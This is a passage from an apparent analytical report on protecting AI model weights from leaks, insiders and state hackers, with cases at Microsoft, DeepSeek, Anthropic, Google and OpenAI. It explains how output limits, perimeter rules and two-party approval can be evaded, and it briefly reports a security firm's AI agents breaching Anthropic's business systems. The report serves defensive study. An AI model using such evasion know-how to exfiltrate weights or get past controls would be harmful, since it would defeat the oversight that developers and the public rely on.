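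Anthropic closed public access on the day *Fortune* told it about the problem and blamed "human error" (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has said how long the files were open, and the reports give no sign that outsiders could change them as well as read them. Anthropic said the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. The company has an interest in saying so, but the files *Fortune* described are consistent with the statement. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported a separate accident in which Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code, but again no weights.

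Outsiders found all three storage exposures. Companies may also find exposures themselves, but those they close quietly rarely become news.

### Keys in public code

Surveys of leaked keys give a broader picture than single cases. In Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, researchers looked at the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that ranges from Anthropic to makers of business software. They left out the few with no presence on GitHub and found that 65% of the rest had leaked at least one verified secret, such as a password or access key. (65% of 50 would be 32.5 companies, so the percentage must refer to a slightly smaller group, whose size Wiz doesn't give.)

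Wiz searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, covering the full history of code changes, deleted copies of projects and the logs of automated jobs. It also identified employees from followers, code contributions and matching accounts on other sites, then searched their personal accounts. It looked for types of key that common scanners miss. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code projects of its own and only 14 members on GitHub.

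The 65% figure counts a key to a minor testing service the same as a key to a company's models, so it is weak evidence of how serious the typical leak was. Wiz also sells tools for finding such leaks. But two of its examples involved stored models or their training data. At one company, which Wiz didn't name, a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site for hosting models. Several employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs, exposed the training data of many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies never reached anyone or got no reply.

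Leaked keys are also common outside AI companies. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from the year before. The number of code changes grew by 43%, so the rate per change fell by about 6%. But GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services, a rise of 81%, or roughly 27% per code change. Most of these keys presumably belong to customers of AI companies. A customer's key typically lets a thief run up a bill or read that customer's data, but it doesn't give access to the developer's stored weights.

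### From a research account to a flagship model

None of the three exposures revealed the weights of a flagship model that its developer was trying to keep secret. The mistakes affected a research group's file-sharing account, a log database and a website's publishing system. Two of these systems existed partly to share files with the public, so staff had good reason to create public links, and occasional mistakes were to be expected. A store of secret weights needs no public links, fewer people can change its settings, and a developer that takes security seriously will review those changes. Such mistakes are therefore probably less likely there than in publishing systems.

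It is also mildly reassuring that no one has publicly reported finding flagship weights in an open container, since security companies constantly scan for open storage and Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database. But the public record probably misses some serious cases. A thief who found the weights first would have no reason to announce it, and honest researchers are limited in what they can open. When Trend Micro investigated another over-broad signed link, Microsoft responded that using a token to open other people's data breaks the rules of its reward programme, and that researchers may report a suspicious link without doing so.

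The cases are more worrying for copies of the weights outside the main store. Microsoft's exposed account contained backups of workstations, and Thiergart said that weights have sometimes sat on researchers' laptops. Backing up such a laptop would put the weights in whatever account holds the backups. RAND scored even a hobbyist as having some chance of success by looking for such a copy.

Small risks also add up across copies. Suppose that a lab has 200 stray copies of a model or its late checkpoints, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one exposure that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The main store could be flawless and the figure would barely change. (These numbers are invented, and no lab has published real ones.)

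A minor system can also expose a major one if it contains keys to it. The Microsoft backups and the DeepSeek logs both contained secrets that might have given access to something more valuable. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers misused internal credentials at Fireworks and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to some of its customers. Although this was an intrusion at a supplier, it shows that a stolen credential can be enough to reach unfinished models.

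### Rules that survive a mistake

Training staff to be careful helps only so much when thousands of people create links and containers. The better remedies limit what a single mistake can do. Here is how four of them would have worked in the three cases:

| Remedy | Microsoft's link | DeepSeek's database | Anthropic's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on public containers | No effect: the account was already private | No effect: it was a database | No effect: the files were in an outside supplier's tool |
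| Links and keys that expire within hours | Would have closed it | No effect: visitors needed no key | No effect: visitors needed no key |
| Access only from the company's own network | Would have closed it | Would have closed it | Would have worked only with drafts stored apart from the public site |
| Regular search for everything open to the internet | Did find it, but staff dismissed the alert | Would probably have found it | Would probably have found it, if it covered suppliers' tools |

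The ban on public containers is the best-known of these remedies. The large cloud providers let an administrator forbid public access across all of a company's accounts, overriding any individual engineer's settings. The ban would have prevented none of the three exposures, but it is still worth having because it prevents mistakes like 302.ai's with very little effort.

A company that publishes some of its models needs an exception, and Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared outside the company. Microsoft used a signed link to a private account to share files that anyone was allowed to download. A public container in an account holding only those files would have been safer, because the account would have contained nothing private to expose.

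Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked credential can be used. Microsoft advises that signed links expire within an hour, but its researchers' link was valid for thirty years. Azure also offers a type of link that lasts at most seven days and is tied to the identity of the person who made it. Another type depends on a policy stored on Azure's side, so an administrator can cancel it without replacing the account key. Wiz suggests blocking account-wide links altogether. With short-lived credentials, however, long training jobs need software to renew their access automatically, and engineers under pressure will be tempted to issue one permanent key instead.

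With an inventory of copies, a developer knows what it has to protect. RAND's second security level already includes preventing stray copies or searching for them regularly. Weights are fairly easy to search for because the files are huge and come in a few standard formats. A scanner can also compare each file's fingerprint with that of the original, but rounding the weights or repacking the file changes the fingerprint, so this check will miss many copies. The search should also cover backups and suppliers' systems, and somebody has to follow up on the alerts.

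Perimeter rules offer the strongest protection for weights. They use the last part of the access formula to block any request that crosses a boundary, even if other rules allow it. A rule on the containers that hold weights blocks requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid key, so a stranger who finds a leaked key on GitHub can't use it from home. A matching rule on the training cluster blocks writes to any container that isn't on an approved list. A researcher who tries to save a checkpoint to a personal or shared research account gets an error message instead of creating a stray copy.

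These rules can check where a file is going but usually not what is in it. To stop weights from leaving, the developer therefore has to block nearly all writes to outside storage from any network that holds weights, including harmless files that researchers want to share. Every exception made for convenience weakens the boundary, so a second authorised person has to agree to any change to the approved list. A developer that rents computing power from several companies has to rebuild the rules in each company's system, and a wrong setting in any of them can let weights out.

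## Staff, contractors and cloud providers with legitimate access

Perimeter rules stop a stranger who has found a leaked key, but not an engineer who works on the approved network and has permission to open the files. Security engineers call anyone with some legitimate access to an organisation's systems an insider, though they disagree about how far the term extends beyond the organisation's own employees. This disagreement affects what a developer's promise to protect its weights covers.

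### Who counts as an insider

The first step of a theft is easy for an engineer with standing access to the weights (permission that never lapses). The login is genuine and opening the files is part of the job, so this step looks like ordinary work.

A hacker who takes over this engineer's laptop is an outsider using an insider's access, even though the engineer has done nothing wrong. The storage service can't distinguish the hacker from a dishonest engineer, so limits on what one account can do work against both. But background checks may catch only the dishonest engineer, and better-protected laptops stop only the hacker. A lab that treats both as "insider risk" may spend heavily on defending against one and believe it has dealt with the other.

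Contractors at labelling firms, who are paid to write and rate answers for training, are insiders for the human feedback data but normally have no access to the weights. Each contractor sees some of the questions and answers, and the firm may have the finished data before the developer does.

The cloud provider's technician is the hardest person to classify. The technician is allowed to open the rack and replace a part in a machine that has the weights in its memory, but not to read the weights. Because this physical access could let the technician read them anyway, "insider" has to be defined by either what people are permitted to do or what they are able to do.

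When counting threats, what people are able to access matters more than what they are permitted to access or who employs them, because a thief will ignore the limits of their permission. Permission and employment still matter for choosing defences. A developer can vet, train and dismiss its own engineers, but it has to rely on a cloud provider to do this for the provider's technicians.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

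In November 2025 this question led to a public argument about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The RSP is the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version then in force included a security standard, ASL-3, that required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. An update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined in the policy as those who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights".

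Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres. Anthropic probably can't watch those machines through its own cameras or check that the access logs are accurate. If a senior executive at one of the three providers ordered a theft, that provider's staff could alter a log or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of their choice. With unlimited physical access to that machine, a competent team could then read the weights from its memory. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the measures data centres would need to prevent this, and that most of them were not yet standard practice.

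Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said the scenario was out of scope, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad reading. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors.

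Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with *authorised* access to the weights. He didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead, even after asking around. The thread therefore contains three readings, with different consequences:

| Reading | Provider's technician | What ASL-3 promised | What Anthropic needs in order to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
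| Anyone who can get at systems that process weights is a sophisticated insider | Sophisticated insider | No protection against this person | Nothing more |
| Only someone with authorised access to the weights is a sophisticated insider | Still in scope | Strong protection | Cloud controls that stop people who can touch the machines |
| Only Anthropic's own staff and contractors are insiders | Outsider, in scope if part of an espionage team | Strong protection | The same cloud controls |

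The policy's security promise made an exception for insiders, so a broader definition of "insider" weakens the promise. Habryka estimated that the broadest reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the exempt group. Their estimates are not directly comparable, because Habryka counted everyone who could reach the machines, not only people with authorised access.

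On the second and third readings, the argument turns on a fact about hardware. One participant in the thread said that Amazon's Nitro system gives its staff no way to read customers' data, whatever their rank, and that an outside audit had found no gaps in this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking it. The audit is good evidence about one provider's design, but it doesn't settle what a team with tools and an executive's backing could do at any of the three. (A later section covers hardware meant to shut the provider out.)

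Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had a motive to steal. He didn't think they had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and at that level of AI capability he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, but about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, though he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

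Habryka was right about the wording, since few readers would guess that a promise to resist corporate espionage leaves out the staff of three large technology companies that also build AI models. It is less clear whether Anthropic was in breach, because outsiders can't inspect the controls it has agreed with its providers. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but any policy that exempts "insiders" without listing them would have the same problem. A clearer policy would name each group (own staff, contractors, provider technicians, provider executives) and include a separate commitment for each. Habryka preferred an explicit exception for the major compute providers.

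### One conviction and two accusations

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the only person convicted in these employee cases. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

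In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven for insufficient evidence of this but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, he is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business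 network.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year. At roughly 3 kilobytes of plain text per page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, about 1/300,000 of the hypothetical 2 TB model. An alarm set to detect terabytes would have missed it. A perimeter rule that approved all of Google's cloud would have missed it too, because Ding's personal account was on the same cloud, so the rule has to list approved accounts individually.

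In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer over an alleged theft of trade secrets that has not been proven. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that the engineer admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets and trying to hide it. PPC Land reports that the engineer was one of about twenty early engineers and had access across all of xAI's systems. The complaint alleges that the engineer uploaded the secrets to personal storage three days before resigning. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing in September 2025, the engineer's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force the engineer to give evidence in a possible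 criminal case. Such an order is not a finding that the theft happened.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which the engineer had planned to join, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any disclosure. Lin treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a normal part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Her ruling didn't decide whether the engineer took the files.

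In the most recent case, federal prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. The engineer was not authorised to enter the room, which had no camera, but nearby cameras had recorded the engineer close to it about six times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the complaint alleges that this camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The complaint also describes repeated searches for information about meeting rooms and their calendars.

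The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The engineer is charged with one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The trial will start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors said that the engineer had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they haven't brought an espionage charge. The court has since released the engineer on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

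The targets in these three cases were documents, code and conversations, and none of the cases is known to involve weights. That fits RAND's view that large files are easier to guard than ideas. It is only modestly reassuring, though, because the record would look the same if employees had stolen weights undetected.

### Copies in other people's hands

Weights have leaked from people the developer had given a copy to. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. These are the one or two irreversible leaks RAND had counted by 2024.

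Neither leak required any hacking. Once a recipient has the file on their own machine, only a contract or licence restricts what they do with it. Mensch said the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show whose copy it was. A watermark may deter a recipient who fears a lawsuit from leaking the file, but it can't undo a leak. A developer that wants outsiders to test a secret model can avoid the problem by keeping the file and letting them send questions to the model over a network.

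That was the arrangement for Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose draft announcement had been left open on the company's website. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would let a limited number of companies test the model. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They used it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

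SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) also says the group relied partly on the member's position as a contractor. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

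This contractor seems to have had insider access to the model's answers but not to its weights. The group could use Mythos, and might have collected answers for distillation, but Anthropic could still shut off its access, whereas the people who downloaded LLaMA have it permanently. Even so, limiting a release to a few dozen companies means trusting everyone at those companies and their suppliers who has a login.

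The incident may also have involved a second supplier, Mercor, a startup that provides AI developers with experts to produce training data. Claw Times, a minor news site, credits *Fortune* with reporting that the group guessed where to find Mythos from naming patterns exposed in a data breach at Mercor earlier in 2026. This second-hand account deserves less weight than Anthropic's confirmation that it was investigating a vendor. If it is right, a leak at one contractor helped people misuse access at another, even though the leaked information was only a set of names. A breach at a firm like Mercor could also expose human feedback directly, since such firms handle it before the developer does.

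Business software gives suppliers another kind of access. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) gives both companies' accounts.

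Each company has an interest in its own version of events, but they agree that somebody got in through a supplier, and neither says the weights were exposed. Cathedral's researchers were outsiders, so this case resembles the hijacked laptop more than the dishonest engineer. Salary records and internal messages would also help someone looking for an employee to bribe.

### Using the weights without holding them

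The simplest defence is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person who can reach the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal them (an invented figure). The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 0.5% with 50 such people and about 18% with 2,000. The gap between Habryka's two estimates therefore matters, although a real recruiter would look for the most useful and most vulnerable person rather than pick one at random.

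Most researchers can work through the restricted interfaces in RAND's third security level, which run their jobs on the weights without letting them read the weights file. An attacker who bribes a researcher or steals a laptop can then only submit jobs.

An attacker who can submit jobs may still try to extract the weights through the results. If the service runs any code a researcher uploads, that code can write a few bytes of the weights into each result. RAND therefore limits the output, and its example limit of 1% a year comes to 20 GB for the 2 TB model. The limit has to apply to all users together. If each of 100 users had a separate 1% allowance, a group of colluding users, or one hacker with all their passwords, could take the whole model in a year.

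Such a limit seriously constrains some research. People who study a model's internals record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. If one layer of the model produces 16,000 numbers per token and each takes up 2 bytes, recording that layer for a million tokens takes 32 GB. One modest experiment would exceed the whole lab's yearly allowance. The researcher has to analyse the activations inside the protected system and export only a summary, or work in an isolated room. Both options are workable, but a quick look at an odd result may take a day. Safety researchers do much of this kind of work, so a lab that saves money on the protected workspace slows down research it particularly needs.

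Restricted interfaces leave a risk from whoever maintains the service, because that person can change what it returns. They also do little to protect small secrets such as the documents Ding took, which were meant for people to read.

### Two-party approval and expiring access

Two-party approval is a rule that a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action. For a copy of the weights, it could work like this:

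1. An engineer requests one specific action, such as copying a particular checkpoint to a particular server, and gives a reason.
2. A second person, whom the engineer can't choose freely, checks the request and approves it with their own physical security key.
3. The system confirms that the two identities are different and issues a credential that works only for this action and expires within hours.
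4. The system records the request, the approval and the copy in a log that neither person can edit.

When a second person must approve access to the files, a dishonest engineer has to recruit or deceive that reviewer. A hacker with one stolen laptop has to get a second one or deceive the reviewer. The rule also protects honest staff, because a criminal gains less by threatening someone who can't open the files alone.

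A two-person rule fails if the second person approves requests without checking them, as someone who gets two hundred a day will learn to do. Someone who gets two a month will probably ask what the copy is for. Labs should therefore require approval for rare actions, such as making a copy or changing the code that handles the weights, and use restricted interfaces for everyday work. Changes to the approval system should also need two people, because an administrator who can switch off the rule or create a second account can act alone.

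Habryka's scenario also shows that a second signature adds little if both approvers work for the cloud provider and report to the executive who wants the weights. One of the two should work for the developer. Even then, requiring signatures only controls what the software will do, so it doesn't stop a technician from opening up the hardware.

Expiring access limits how long each person can open the files. If 100 engineers each need them for four hours a week, then on average only two or three have access at any given moment, compared with all 100 under standing access. A hacker who takes over a laptop at a random time will probably be unable to open the files. But the hacker can wait until the laptop's owner next has access, and a dishonest engineer can request access. Anthropic was therefore sensible, in its old policy, to group people who "can request time-limited access" with those who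 have permanent access.

Letting someone's access expire or dismissing them also does not recover files they have already taken. Even if Google had closed all of Ding's work accounts on the day he resigned, he would still have had the documents on his own computer.

How much access controls slow research depends heavily on how often people have to wait for approval. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day and wait fifteen minutes for each, the lab loses up to 100 hours of work a day. If they need approval only twice a month, it loses about five hours a day. Anthropic has told investors that its safeguards against model theft delayed frontier training by more than a month.

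### Vetting, monitoring and nationality

Checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding. He joined Google in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing three years later, when a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. RAND's third security level includes new checks every six months on people with sensitive access. At least three of these checks would have fallen between his first upload and his resignation. During that time he was negotiating a job elsewhere, running a company and pitching to investors, which a check on outside work could have revealed.

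Monitoring between those checks is meant to catch warning signs, such as unusual downloads or visits to rooms a person has no work reason to enter. Each sign usually has an innocent explanation. Many employees look up meeting rooms, and the searches in the OpenAI complaint attract attention mainly because of the device. Thieves are also rare, so most of the people flagged will be innocent. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest people. It will flag about 50 honest employees, so fewer than 2% of those flagged will be guilty. The flags are useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, but they are very weak grounds for firing anyone.

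Investigators with fifty names to check and little time will be tempted to start with foreign nationals, and there is some reason to do so. A government can threaten a citizen's relatives at home or appeal to patriotism, and Ding applied to a Chinese government talent scheme. The attackers at RAND's upper levels are states, which recruit people they have leverage over.

Nationality is a bad filter for insider threats. Even if 3 in 10,000 citizens of one country would steal, compared with 1 in 10,000 other people, the filter would flag 9,997 innocent people for every 3 thieves. It would also miss people who steal for money, for a rival at home or out of enthusiasm for open models, which may have motivated the LLaMA leak. A state that knows about the filter can recruit someone with a different passport. A lab that treats its foreign researchers as suspects will lose some of them, and the rest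 will be less likely to report approaches from foreign governments.

The Ding case also shows the risk of assuming that a thief with ties to a country works for its government. A jury found that he intended to benefit China's government, but the judge later found that the evidence couldn't support that conclusion. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, although some government work requires citizenship. A lab that needs stricter vetting for a role can apply it to everyone in that role and ask about specific pressures, such as undisclosed jobs, debts, obligations to any government, and relatives someone could threaten. Some questions will still weigh more heavily on people with family abroad. The lab can reduce the unfairness by letting them explain and appeal, and by making its interfaces and approvals strong enough that it doesn't have to guess who is loyal.

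## Intrusions by states and by attackers armed with AI

A state can recruit a lab's employee, keep a stock of zero-days, break into the lab's suppliers, and wait years for an opening. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations.

Patient attackers often target suppliers. Security researchers have followed one Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, for more than twenty years, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, reported that industry links the group to a 2011 break-in at the security company RSA. The intruders stole secret keys used to generate login codes for a product with tens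 of millions of users, so a single theft threatened logins at many other companies.

States also have legal power over firms at home. RAND mostly assumes in its scores that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that security is much harder for a lab whose own country's intelligence services have a history of running cyber or physical operations on home soil. A lab's foreign offices and suppliers are also harder to secure, because their staff may have to obey a government that wants the weights.

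The two state classes in RAND's scheme, OC4 and OC5, differ in both size and method. A leading state runs so many OC4 operations that it mostly has to reuse tools that already work, while an OC5 operation has enough people and time to invent a new method for one target. RAND lists many attacks that states developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A lab that finds an intruder may not be able to tell which class it is facing, because a state with an OC5 budget will still use simple methods, such as guessing a password, when they work. The intrusions that become public are probably mostly OC4, since OC5 operations are rare and their planners spend heavily on avoiding detection.

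### Google, 2009

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. One of their main goals seemed to be to access the email of Chinese human rights activists.

Google didn't say how the intruders got in, but the *New York Times* did, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* summarises the account. An employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message, which gave the intruders access to the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of developers at Google's Californian headquarters, and then the developers' code repository. They copied the source code of the system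 that checked passwords for nearly all of Google's web services, but not the passwords themselves.

The raid on the password system took less than two days, according to G5 Cyber Security's *NYTimes Report*, which is a weak source for the figure because it is a short repost of another site's summary. If the report is right, Google noticed within a couple of weeks at most, which was quick but still too late. Some of the other victims had not noticed intruders who had been in their networks for a couple of years.

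Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described the company's security at the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Anyone who got past the outer defenses could go almost anywhere in the network. Google responded by checking every user and device at each internal service, rather than trusting those already on its network. Developers should protect stored weights the same way. They should assume that an intruder already controls some employee's laptop, and trust requests from the office network no more than requests from outside it.

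The Register (2010) reported that the intruders first moved the stolen code to machines at Rackspace, a commercial web host in Texas, and then to an unknown destination. A filter that blocked traffic to China would have let the code through. This is a good reason to allow traffic only to a short list of approved destinations instead of blocking a list of suspicious ones. If an intruder needs only two days to steal data, an analyst who reviews the logs once a week will usually find the theft after the data has left.

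### A signing key from 2016

In May 2023, Storm-0558 began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. It got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The group did this without those people's passwords. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the signing key can write a valid token for any user the key covers. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens made it work for company and government accounts as well.

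Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them entirely after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. Microsoft put keeping the service running ahead of keeping its keys secret, and a lab could plausibly make the same choice in the middle of a training run.

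Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Its best lead is an earlier intrusion, from April to August 2021, in which the group searched Microsoft's network for material on identity systems. Microsoft had bought a small networking company in 2020 and later gave one of that company's engineers a corporate login. It now believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key during this intrusion. If the group did, it had the key for at least 21 months before the first known use.

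The detection was partly luck. On 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access, the State Department's security team saw something odd in its mail system. The next day, an alert the team had written itself went off. The alert used detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium extra, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft cancelled the key about a week later. Microsoft said the email theft began on 15 May, but its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the theft may have started earlier.

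The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers already used controls that would have stopped or limited the attack:

- The provider records every token it issues and rejects any token that isn't in the record, so a forged one fails even with a perfect signature.
- Software replaces signing keys automatically and often, for example every month.
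- Each key covers one customer, so a stolen key opens one customer's data.
- Keys stay in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules.

Because Microsoft couldn't trace the theft, the board also recommended that all providers log every access to such keys and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

The email theft is also relevant to stored weights. The board noted that the key could have opened other cloud applications that accepted it. A thief with a similar key for the identity system guarding a weight store could pose as an authorised engineer. Even two-party approval could fail, because the thief could sign in as both the engineer and the reviewer. Two-party approval withstands this attack only if each approval carries a signature from a physical device, and the identity system can't forge that signature. A lab that rents storage also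 depends on how well its provider guards keys that the lab will never see.

### A forgotten test account

In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, the attackers first got in by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login factor. Microsoft calls the attackers Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, making few attempts on each and sending them through home internet connections to avoid setting off alarms for repeated failures from one place.

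According to Microsoft (2024), the attackers used the test account to reach an old test application that had broad rights over Microsoft's corporate systems. They created new applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes. They then read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

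The Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft began in late November 2023, and the company's security team detected it on 12 January, about seven weeks later. A week after that, Microsoft (2024) announced that it had no evidence that the attackers had accessed source code or AI systems. In March, however, Microsoft said that the attackers were using secrets from stolen email and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems, according to a post quoted by the blogger Dissent (2024) in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*.

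No single step in this chain required a state's resources. A patient criminal could have guessed the password, and the forgotten application made most of the later steps possible. A lab should therefore keep an inventory of permissions alongside the inventory of stray copies described earlier, listing every account and program that can reach the weights, directly or indirectly. The dangerous entries are probably the ones nobody remembers creating. People also paste passwords and keys into messages even when repeatedly told not to, so after any email break-in, a lab has to replace every secret the messages contained. Short-lived credentials make this much easier, since most of them will already have expired.

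### The break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how its AI technologies worked from a forum where employees discussed them. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous people quoted in a *New York Times* article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). It doesn't include how the hacker got in or how long the breach took to detect.

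OpenAI's executives reportedly believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, warned its board in a memo that the company wasn't doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal political, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

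By the executives' account, this attack was of a much lower class than the ones on Google and Microsoft. But the first signs of a state operation can look like the work of one person, as the guessed password at Microsoft shows. The FBI might have recognised tools or addresses from other cases, so by not calling it, OpenAI gave up the best available check on its guess that the attacker was a private individual. A private individual, if that is who it was, obtained design details of the sort that RAND now treats as harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across conversations and documents throughout a company.

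### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

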